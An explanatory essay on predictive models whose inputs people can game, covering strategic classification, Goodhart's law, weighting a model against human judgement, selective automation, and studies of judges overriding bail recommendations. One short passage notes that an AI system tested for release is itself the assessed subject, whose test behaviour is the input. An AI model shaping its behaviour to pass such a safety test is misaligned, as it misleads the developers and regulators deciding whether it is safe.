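# Relying on predictive models whose inputs people can manipulate

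## What does it mean to rely on a model whose inputs people can shape?

Lenders, courts, hospitals, employers and regulators use predictive models to help them make decisions about people and firms. A predictive model takes recorded facts about a case, its inputs, and estimates something nobody can observe yet, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will need to return to hospital. The people and firms have a stake in the decision and often have some control over the inputs. An institution that relies on the model therefore has to consider both how well it predicts and whether the inputs still indicate what they did before anyone had a reason to change them. Computer scientists study the second problem as strategic classification, and economists encountered it earlier in monetary policy.

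SCHUFA, a private credit agency in Germany, computes scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It places the person in a group of others with comparable characteristics and assumes that he or she will behave as the group did. SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the individual elements and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is the source of these facts.

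The lender is the institution, which makes the decision. OQ is the agent, a person, firm or AI system that gains from a favourable decision and can change the model's inputs. If a loan officer read her file and formed a view of it apart from the score, that view was the institution's own judgement. The decision rule is however the lender turned the inputs, and any judgement of its own, into a yes or a no. Neither the lender nor OQ owned the model. The German court that referred the case pointed out that a lender could not explain such a score to an applicant, because it does not have the information. Such a lender also has little way of knowing which entries an applicant could easily change.

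### The order of moves

In the 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata describes the usual sequence. The institution commits to a rule and announces it. The agent, who knows the rule and her own facts, chooses which facts to present. The model then predicts from what she presented, and the institution decides. She compares what a better decision is worth to her with what the change would cost. For example, an applicant who values a loan at €500 will spend €200 on a change that secures it, but not €600. Agents differ in gaming ability, which is how far they can move an input for a given reward. The institution never observes the original facts. Podimata notes that it cannot infer them even if it knows everyone's costs, since an applicant who reports a figure exactly at the cut-off may have started there or raised the figure to reach it.

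Real cases fit this description only loosely. Agents seldom know the full rule, and OQ could not get it by asking. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that agents who cannot see the rule will still try to improve their result. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) add in *Strategic Classification* that a secret rule may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. People may also respond less neatly than the theory assumes, and *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own model. The order of moves is also an assumption. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023), when agents take time to adapt, an institution that plans for their response can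 reach a different stable outcome from one that reacts afterwards.

### From ignoring the model to full reliance

An institution can ignore the model and use only its own judgement, or it can rely on the model fully, so that the model's output alone determines the decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares these two extremes with a person who has the model's help, and finds that how the three rank depends partly on how well that person combines their own judgement with the model's output. Anything between the extremes is partial reliance, which takes two forms.

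The first form is to weight every case. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 10% and a loan officer puts it at 20%. The bank combines them as

$$p = w\,m + (1-w)\,j$$

where *m* is the model's estimate, *j* the officer's, and *w* a weight between 0 and 1. With *w* at 0.5 the combined estimate is 15%; with *w* at 0.75 it is 12.5%. If the bank lends below 14%, the weight decides whether this applicant gets the money. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a decision maker who spreads weight in this way over an adviser, an AI assistant and her own prior judgement, according to how precise she believes each to be. Her belief can go out of date. A score that earned its weight on honest inputs may keep that weight after applicants have learned to move it, and economic models give reasons for an institution to set *w* lower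 than honest inputs would justify.

The second form is to divide the cases between the model and a person. The bank might automatically approve applicants when the model's estimate is below 5%, refuse them when it is above 25%, and leave the rest to the officer. The applicant at 10% then goes to the officer, who estimates 20% and refuses. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studies a version for content moderation, in which people specify the kinds of input on which they trust the model and let it handle those alone. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a person who cannot see every detail of a case sorts cases into categories and decides which categories to delegate. If she chooses well, she and the model together do at least as well as either would alone, since she could have delegated everything or nothing. The model that performs best alone may not be the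 best one for her to delegate to.

Those arguments leave out what happens when agents can choose their category, which affects the two forms differently. Suppose the applicant lowers the model's estimate from 10% to 6%. Under equal weighting, the combined figure falls from 15% to 13%, and she gets the loan. Under the divided system, she is still in the officer's band, so the change doesn't help her. But if she can lower the estimate to 4%, the divided system approves her automatically, regardless of the officer's doubts. Weighting reduces the effect of every change, while dividing blocks small changes but gives full effect to any that cross the line.

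Institutions do not always describe their reliance on a model accurately. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, said that lenders made the decisions. According to a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and therefore treated the score itself as the decision. Overrides, decisions in which a person departs from the model's recommendation, were evidently rare for low scores. This does not show whether good scores led to approval as reliably, since a bank can rely fully on a model for its refusals and hardly at all for its approvals. Agreement with a model is also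 imperfect evidence of reliance, because a careful officer who had never seen the scores might have refused many of the same people.

### Gaming, improvement and falsification

Gaming means changing an input to get a better decision without changing the quality that the institution cares about. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a school admissions office could use the number of books at home as a predictor, because studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books. Parents who heard of this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The books would be real and the count accurate, so Hardt and colleagues define gaming as strategic behaviour that is "not dishonest or against the rules" but brings an unintended advantage.

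Improvement changes the input by changing the quality itself. A student who studies more and passes the admission threshold has become a better candidate, which the college should welcome. Podimata distinguishes improvement from manipulation by whether the input causes the quality. Working on a cause raises the quality, but some inputs are only proxies, and changing them leaves the quality as it was, as when someone opens more credit cards to raise a credit score.

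Improvement and gaming are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* lists retaking the SAT, the American college admissions test, as an example of manipulation, along with switching schools and taking easier classes. But a student who learns algebra before retaking the test has improved, and may get the same score as one who learned to guess efficiently, which is mostly gaming.

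Falsification makes the record untrue, as when an applicant forges a payslip. As with gaming, the underlying quality doesn't change, but the remedies differ. A phone call to the employer exposes the forged payslip, but checking can't expose the books in the attic as gaming, because they really are there. An institution that responds to gaming with stricter verification may therefore end up with accurate inputs that predict very little.

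OQ wanted entries removed because, she said, they were false, and her request fits none of these descriptions. If she was right, removing them would have made the input more accurate. An institution that treats every attempt to alter a file as gaming will also reject corrections.

### Who does the shaping

The person being judged can shape a model's inputs, but someone else often has more skill at it or more to gain. Intermediaries fill in many of the forms. A loan officer on commission can choose the more flattering of two defensible income figures, and a clinic that is paid more for sicker patients has a reason to record every diagnosis it can. The intermediary may also make the recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes an adviser who anticipates how the decision maker will weigh the advice and slants it to move the final decision towards the adviser's own objective.

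Some agents are hostile, meaning the institution would rather not deal with them at all. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers will change whatever a filter looks for, but only within limits, because one who removes the link to malicious software from his message evades the filter but defeats his own purpose. A spammer and the institution using the filter have no common interest, unlike a good student and a good college, who both gain from an admission.

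A language model can write the text of an application that another model scores, and the applicant may not know which phrases affected the score. An AI system can also be the subject of the assessment. When a developer or regulator tests it to decide whether it is safe to release, its behaviour in the test is the input.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from a paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Moses, 1983, *Financial Innovations and Monetary Policy*). The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in 1976 with others from a 1975 conference in Sydney, identifies it in a bibliography as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

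The regularity he had in mind linked the stock of money to the rest of the economy. Moses describes how American banks developed repurchase agreements and accounts that swept balances elsewhere while the authorities watched and tried to control M1, a narrow measure of money available for everyday payments. The money stayed available during the day but was missing from the reports compiled at the end of it. M1 was an input, and the banks changed it without much changing what it was supposed to measure.

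Later writers have broadened Goodhart's law. Hardt and colleagues state it as a rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes the public's goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, apply the name to several distinct ways in which optimizing a metric becomes useless or harmful. The original wording is more useful here because a predictive model is built on observed statistical regularities, and a decision rule based on the model puts pressure on them for control purposes. The original is also more cautious, since it holds only that a regularity will *tend* to collapse. How far it does so depends on how easily people can change the input. For example, thirty years of regular mortgage payments are much harder to arrange than an attic full of books.

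In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) wanted policymakers to keep money growth as a cross-check. This is a case for partial reliance, although people usually invoke Goodhart's name against relying on measures at all. He complained that policymakers had gone from treating money growth as the centrepiece of policy to paying it little or no attention, and said he did not much deserve the credit he received for undermining monetarism.

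### Other ways for a model to go wrong

Manipulation differs from random error because it changes with the decision rule. Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score at least 60 out of 100, and clerical errors move scores by up to 5 points either way. Some applicants who deserve 58 pass and some who deserve 62 fail. If the bank raises the cut-off to 65, the errors stay the same size and affect the same people. Now suppose instead that applicants can raise their own scores by up to 5 points, and will do so if it gets them the loan. With the cut-off at 60, everyone between 55 and 60 moves up to 60 and everyone else reports honestly. If the bank raises the cut-off to 65, those applicants stop manipulating their scores and the ones between 60 and 65 start. The bank therefore cannot measure the errors once under the old rule and correct for them under the new one.

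Training data is corrupted when someone tampers with the past cases from which the model learns, which makes the model wrong from the start. With gaming, the model may have learned accurately from past cases, and the problem begins when people respond to its use. An institution that retrains on gamed inputs can have both problems. Predictions can also get worse because the world changes for reasons unrelated to the rule, as when a recession makes a given income a worse guide to repayment. Computer scientists call this concept drift, and it can look just like gaming in the accuracy figures alone.

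### What counts as a safety failure

A wrong decision is a safety failure when an institution passes a dangerous case as safe and the result is serious harm to third parties or to a system that many people depend on. For example, a regulator might certify a machine that injures bystanders, or many lenders might trust the same inflated scores until their losses threaten the banking system. If the lender was mistaken about OQ, the harm fell on OQ herself, so the mistake is a question of fairness rather than safety. A bank that lends to one person who cannot repay takes an ordinary business loss.

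Gaming reduces safety more than its effect on accuracy suggests, because agents manipulate their inputs to get approved. If a regulator tests 1,000 products, 10 of them dangerous, a test with a 5% random error rate in both directions misjudges about 50 products. Nearly all of these are safe products that it fails, and it passes only 0.5 dangerous products on average. A second test makes no random errors, but the makers of dangerous products can game it and succeed half the time. Its only errors are the 5 dangerous products it passes, so it is 99.5% accurate, against 95% for the first test, but it passes ten times as many dangerous products.

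## How much weight should a model get when its inputs are honest?

When nobody has tampered with the inputs, choosing how much weight to give a model is a statistical problem with a known solution. As an invented example, suppose a bank wants to predict what an applicant will earn next year. Its model predicts €40,000 and its loan officer predicts €44,000. The bank has compared both sources' past predictions with what applicants went on to earn and found both unbiased, meaning that neither errs in one direction on average. Measured in thousands of euros, the model's errors have a variance of 4 and the officer's a variance of 9, so the model typically misses by about €2,000 and the officer by about €3,000.

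### Weighting two estimates

If the model gets weight *w* and the officer gets the rest, the variance of the combined estimate's error is

$$w^2\sigma_m^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_j^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_j$$

where σ<sub>m</sub> and σ<sub>j</sub> are the standard deviations of the model's and the officer's errors (here 2 and 3) and ρ is the correlation between those errors. A correlation of 0 means that the officer's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that minimises the variance:

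$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_j^2-\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_j}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_j}$$

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits this approach to Bates and Granger, who worked it out for pairs of forecasts in 1969.

If the errors are independent, the model gets 9/13 of the weight, or about 69%. The combined prediction is €41,231 and its error variance is 36/13, or about 2.77. That is 31% lower than the model's own variance of 4, even though the officer is clearly the worse predictor. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more alike:

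| Correlation between errors | Weight on the model | Weight on own judgement | Combined error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/13 (0.69) | 4/13 (0.31) | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 6/7 (0.86) | 1/7 (0.14) | 3.86 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 3.81 |

If the model's errors and the officer's errors have a correlation of 2/3, the model gets all the weight because the officer's forecast adds nothing. That threshold is the smaller standard deviation of the errors divided by the larger. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives this ratio as the general limit below which combining two unbiased forecasts helps.

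Above the threshold the officer's weight turns negative. At a correlation of 0.8 the officer tends to exaggerate the model's errors, so when he predicts more than the model does, the model has probably predicted too much as well. In theory the bank should then go below €40,000, but to do so it would need to know the correlation very precisely. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that in this range the uncertainty of the result depends strongly on the correlation. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) adds that shared error is difficult to estimate from a limited sample and that weights can be unstable when they are allowed to go negative. A bank with a few dozen past cases would do better not to let the officer's weight fall below zero.

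A person's own judgement deserves weight when it draws on information the model lacks. Suppose the bank has another officer who typically misses by only €2,500. She is more accurate than her colleague, but she works from the same file as the model, and her errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's. Because that equals the model's typical error divided by hers (€2,000 / €2,500), the best weight for her estimate is zero. Her less accurate colleague visits applicants at work, and his errors are unrelated to the model's, so including his estimate cuts the error variance by 31%. Training officers to read files the way the model does may therefore make them more accurate but less useful as a supplement to the model.

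### Dividing the cases

A single weight treats every case alike, although a model may be nearly certain about one applicant and have almost no information about another. An institution can instead let the model decide some cases and send the rest to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to find the best division, and the results below come from an August 2026 version. The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. An AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. These probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true.

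The method depends on a single function, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the assessment *x*. The designer estimates it by showing people assessments and counting how often they are right at each value of *x*. *V* reflects what people know, how well they combine it with the assessment and whether they bother to look anything up. Agarwal and colleagues call *V* a sufficient statistic because the designer doesn't need to separate these influences.

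To get a policy from *V*, the designer compares *V* at each assessment *x* with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Following an assessment of 0.9 is right 90% of the time, so if people who see 0.9 are right only 85% of the time, the designer should automate those cases. At 0.5 the AI is no better than a coin toss, so any person who does better should decide. Because the designer sorts cases by the AI's output, nobody has to decide when to override it, whereas a judge with a risk score does.

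The designer also has to choose how much to tell the people who decide the remaining cases. If *V* is convex (curves upwards), it is best to show them the exact assessment. Replacing assessments of 0.4 and 0.6 with "about 0.5" would then lower accuracy, because *V* at 0.5 is lower than the average of *V* at 0.4 and 0.6. But a confident assessment might make people stop looking for evidence. If this effect were strong enough, *V* would curve downwards instead, and some vagueness would help.

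A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the assessment she is given, since she could always follow it. So under this method, automation helps only when people combine information badly or put in less effort.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the research platform Prolific. In July 2024, 1,501 participants from the United States each judged 30 statements drawn from a database of about 42,000 built from Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o assessed the statements without internet access. Participants saw its assessment and a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy. In September 2024, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies that Agarwal and colleagues had chosen using their first estimate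 of *V*.

In the first stage, participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did much better than the AI when its assessment was near the middle (62% correct at 0.5, compared with the AI's 50%), but worse when it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, because they gave its confident assessments too little weight.

Most of this under-response came from participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1, so a campaign to build trust in the model would have done little for these participants. An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal co-wrote, found the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues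 suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves. An institution therefore can't assume that its staff will err in the way these participants did.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with an assessment of 1 than on one with 0.5. In the second stage, measures of effort were 9% to 11% lower when people saw the assessments than when they didn't. The lower effort reduced the quality of their own information only modestly, so *V* stayed roughly convex and full disclosure was still the best choice.

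The second stage produced these results, with the AI's own accuracy for comparison:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessments | 68.9% |
| People, with the exact assessment | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three coarse assessments | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people without help elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people with the assessment elsewhere | 74.9% |

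Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, beat both full reliance on the AI and letting people see everything and make the final decision. Showing people the AI's assessments of the cases left to them made no detectable difference. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical rule combining each participant's answer with the AI's assessment in the best possible way could achieve 75.3%. People added little when the AI was confident, and its assessments helped them little when it was unsure, so in this task an institution that divided its cases well had almost nothing left to gain from weighting people's answers against the AI's.

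The method's predictions came within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies. Its largest miss was for people working without assessments, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also fairly easy for them. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys. This assumption fails when people and the AI draw heavily on the same evidence. Here they did not, since the correlation between their assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. If staff use the same file as the model, an institution should test the policy it intends to use, because predictions from *V* may be misleading.

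Because GPT-4o is an old model, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They reused their estimate of *V* and ran no new experiment with people. With web search, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would now send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3. Letting people decide every case after seeing Sol's assessment would score 83.0%, less than Sol would score alone. These figures may understate Sol's accuracy, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors they checked came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

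Judged on accuracy alone, this is a good argument for relying almost entirely on a strong model to check facts of this kind. It is a weaker argument for doing so in lending or medicine, because the participants were amateurs and the facts were mostly things that anyone, including the model, could look up. A loan officer who has met the applicant may know things that no search would find, and her bank would have to estimate its own *V*.

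### Where human effort changes the decision

An institution that automates part of its work still has to decide which cases its staff should review. Giving them the cases the model is least certain about may waste their time, because what they find may not change the decision. In a medical example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag it, the chance is 83.1%.

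The same arithmetic shows which patients the doctor should examine. If she flags a patient whom the AI has cleared, the chance of disease is only about 2%. Suppose the hospital treats patients when the chance is above 50%. Her examination can then change the decision only for the roughly 1,070 patients in every 100,000 whom the AI has flagged, so examining all 100,000 would lead to the same treatments. The AI misses 30 of the 100 patients who have the disease, but the doctor couldn't get them treated either, because her flag alone isn't enough.

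Effort also has to go to the right parts of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider a decision that depends on several factors, all of which an AI rates cheaply, while a person has time to rate only a few. Under a linear model with squared error, the value of asking the person about a single factor *j* is

$$R_j = \beta_j^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

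Here H<sub>j</sub><sup>⊥</sup> is the part of the person's rating that the AI's ratings can't predict, and β<sub>j</sub> is how much the expected outcome changes when that part changes by one point.

Suppose (with invented figures) that a loan officer can rate either a firm's management or its premises. The value of asking for a rating is β² times the variance of its unpredictable part. If β is 0.5 and the variance is 4 for management, the value is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If β is 0.8 and the variance is 1 for premises, the value is 0.64. The officer should therefore rate the management, even though a point on the premises matters more. Now suppose the AI rates every firm's premises exactly three points higher than the officer would. The bank would learn nothing from the officer's visits, even though he and the AI disagree about every firm, because it could predict his ratings by subtracting three from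 the AI's.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence, and had language models rate every paper on each. With human ratings on only the three aspects the rule selected, the average error was within 0.013 points of the error with human ratings on all ten. The rule selected the same aspects for every paper, so a conference could have fixed its questions in advance. Asking people to rate the aspects where they disagreed most with the AI worked substantially worse.

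However, Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human ratings from finished reviews, so no reviewer answered only three questions. The reviewers had already considered the whole paper, and a reviewer who looked only at originality might judge it differently. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their errors are probably lower than an institution would see in practice.

### When an informative prediction makes decisions worse

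The best weight depends on how much the two sources' errors overlap, but people often treat shared evidence as if it were independent. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Enke and Zimmermann have documented it in experiments. Suppose a doctor reads a scan and suspects a tumour, and an AI that has analysed the same scan reports a high probability of one. If she treats the AI's report as independent evidence, she will become more certain than the scan justifies.

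The bank can make the same mistake by assuming that the errors are independent. If their correlation is actually 0.5, the model should get 6/7 of the weight, but the bank gives it only 9/13. The combined error variance is then 684/169, or about 4.05, which is slightly worse than the variance of 4 from using the model alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when people would do better without the AI's help. It treats the person and the AI as drawing on a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of a source is one divided by its error variance, and the framework writes τ<sub>0</sub> for the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ<sub>H</sub> for the person's and τ<sub>A</sub> for the AI's. Working alone, the person has an expected squared error of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>). If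 she sees the AI's prediction and ignores the overlap, her expected squared error is

$$\frac{S+2\lambda\tau_A}{S^2}$$

where *S* is the sum of the three precisions. With no overlap this comes to 1/*S*, the error she would have if the sources really were independent. Anything above that is the penalty for the overlap.

Suppose τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are 1, τ<sub>A</sub> is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.7. Alone, the person has an expected error of 0.5. If she uses the AI's prediction but ignores the overlap, her error rises to 0.512, a small increase of about 2%. If she allows for the overlap, it falls to 0.486, so the prediction does contain useful information. When the overlap is below one half, a prediction helps even someone who ignores the overlap completely. Above one half, it helps her only if the AI is precise enough, which in this example means a τ<sub>A</sub> above 0.8.

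*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, suggests that it may often be smaller still, because people discount what an AI tells them. In the paper's model, a person multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor β, where 1 means no discount. If she ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own, she can lose accuracy as the AI improves, but only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. Distrust partly protects her because she counts the shared evidence less than twice. Raising her trust to 1 could therefore make her decisions worse.

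Kong and colleagues estimated trust from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have (β = 0.285). At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a better AI could do harm. GPT-4o alone did better than people working with it. Correcting people's trust would have recovered about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama.

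The overlap in these data was fairly low, so Kong and colleagues could measure trust precisely but learned little about whether people noticed the overlap. Together with the fact-checking experiment, this means there is better evidence that people neglect a good model's advice than that they double count. Selective automation addresses the problem of people giving a confident model too little weight. For double counting, the group proposes training models to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has.

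### The assumption of a fixed error

All these methods assume that the model's error doesn't depend on how much the institution uses the model. In the income example, the model's error variance is 4 whether the bank gives the model a tenth of the weight or all of it. Selective automation makes the same assumption about calibration. If 90% of the statements rated 0.9 are true before the designer starts to automate them, 90% must still be true afterwards.

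The assumption was safe in the fact-checking experiment because the people who wrote the statements gained nothing when participants believed them. Loan applicants do gain from inflating their income, and they gain more when the bank gives the model more weight. The error variance σ<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup> therefore changes with *w*, so a formula that treats it as a constant no longer gives the best weight.

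## Do decision-makers know when to overrule a model?

Most courts, hospitals and employers that use a predictive model leave the final decision to a person, hoping they will notice what the model missed. It is hard to tell whether they do, because overriding the model often prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened if it had been followed. If a judge jails a defendant whom the model would have released, nobody learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble.

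### Measuring a judge against the model

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem for bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law directs judges to release most defendants before trial and to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new offense. The judge receives a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. The model recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

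An override may only mean that the judge is more lenient, or stricter, than the people who set the model's cut-off. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the model at her own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here M<sub>j</sub> is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge *j* released. M<sub>s(j)</sub> is the rate that would have resulted from releasing the same share of defendants in order of the model's scores, lowest first. The difference, M<sub>j</sub> − M<sub>s(j)</sub>, is zero if the judge ranks defendants as the model does. A positive difference means her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

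The 80% of defendants the model would release include some whom the judge detained, so nobody saw how they would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues estimate this using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one judge releases 90% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 13% of those she releases commit misconduct. Another judge releases 95% of such defendants, and 13.5% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimated misconduct rate if the model released the whole group is 14%. Angelova and colleagues fit the line to all 62 judges and do this for a range of risk-score cut-offs.

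The method depends on extending that line correctly. For the defendants whom the model recommends releasing, a straight line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% and a more flexible one gives 12.8%. But the extension is short, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, their main result hardly changed.

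### Nine judges in ten did worse than the model

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the model would have had at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, although this share has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 keeps the 90% figure.

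The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the rate among those they detained would have been only about 9%. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the 9% could easily be six points too high or too low. But if the judges had been good at picking out the riskiest people, the rate among detained defendants should have been well above 15.9%.

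Angelova and colleagues also considered whether the judges were pursuing another goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. They repeated the analysis counting only violent arrests, and again weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the model. The court's model was easy to beat by current standards, since it only adds up points for facts such as age and prior arrests. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

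The remaining 10% of judges did better than the model. This was more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise). The estimates of each judge's performance are too imprecise to identify exactly who belongs to the 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compared a slightly broader group, the judges with at least about a one-in-ten chance of being better than the model, with everyone else. They call these judges high-skill and the others low-skill.

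The high-skill judges overrode the model no less often than other judges. They released similar shares of defendants at every risk score and gave about the same weight to the facts that the model uses. Experience, gender, race, politics and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

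The groups differed in how they used information that the model lacks. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these facts predicted little about misconduct. They were more lenient than high-skill judges when there were aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as a perceived threat to a victim. They also overreacted to news of a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while that of high-skill judges barely changed. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, and low-skill judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

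Much of the low-skill judges' poor performance came from inconsistency. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that imitated how each group used the recorded facts. The high-skill judges made better decisions than the model's imitation of them, so whatever they added from case to case was useful. The low-skill judges made worse decisions than the model's imitation of them, so the court could have improved decisions by using the imitation instead.

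All of these judges knew little about the defendants. They usually decided before the hearing, based on the report. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. The result may therefore not hold for staff who gather their own information.

### Other evidence on overrides

Employers have had similar results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to an early draft, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so locations that had it could be compared with those that didn't yet. In another early draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overruled the test ended up with worse workers on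 average. If they had been acting on useful information that the test missed, they should have ended up with better ones.

This comparison concerns managers' habits, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. A manager who overrides the test twice a year, each time for a good reason, would not stand out in it. In the bail study, how often judges overrode the model did not indicate their skill. So a limit on the number of overrides would have helped the firms Hoffman and colleagues studied, but it would have restricted the best bail judges as much as the worst.

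The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients. Doctors presumably want the best for their families, so some of these departures may reflect their greater knowledge.

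Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues found that the combination did best in only 16 of 53 articles. This is a demanding standard, since the combination can beat the person alone and still not meet it. The losses in the meta-analysis came mainly from decision tasks. Combining the two helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising the AI's mistakes. If so, this is a problem for institutions, because they usually buy a model to do something their staff do less well.

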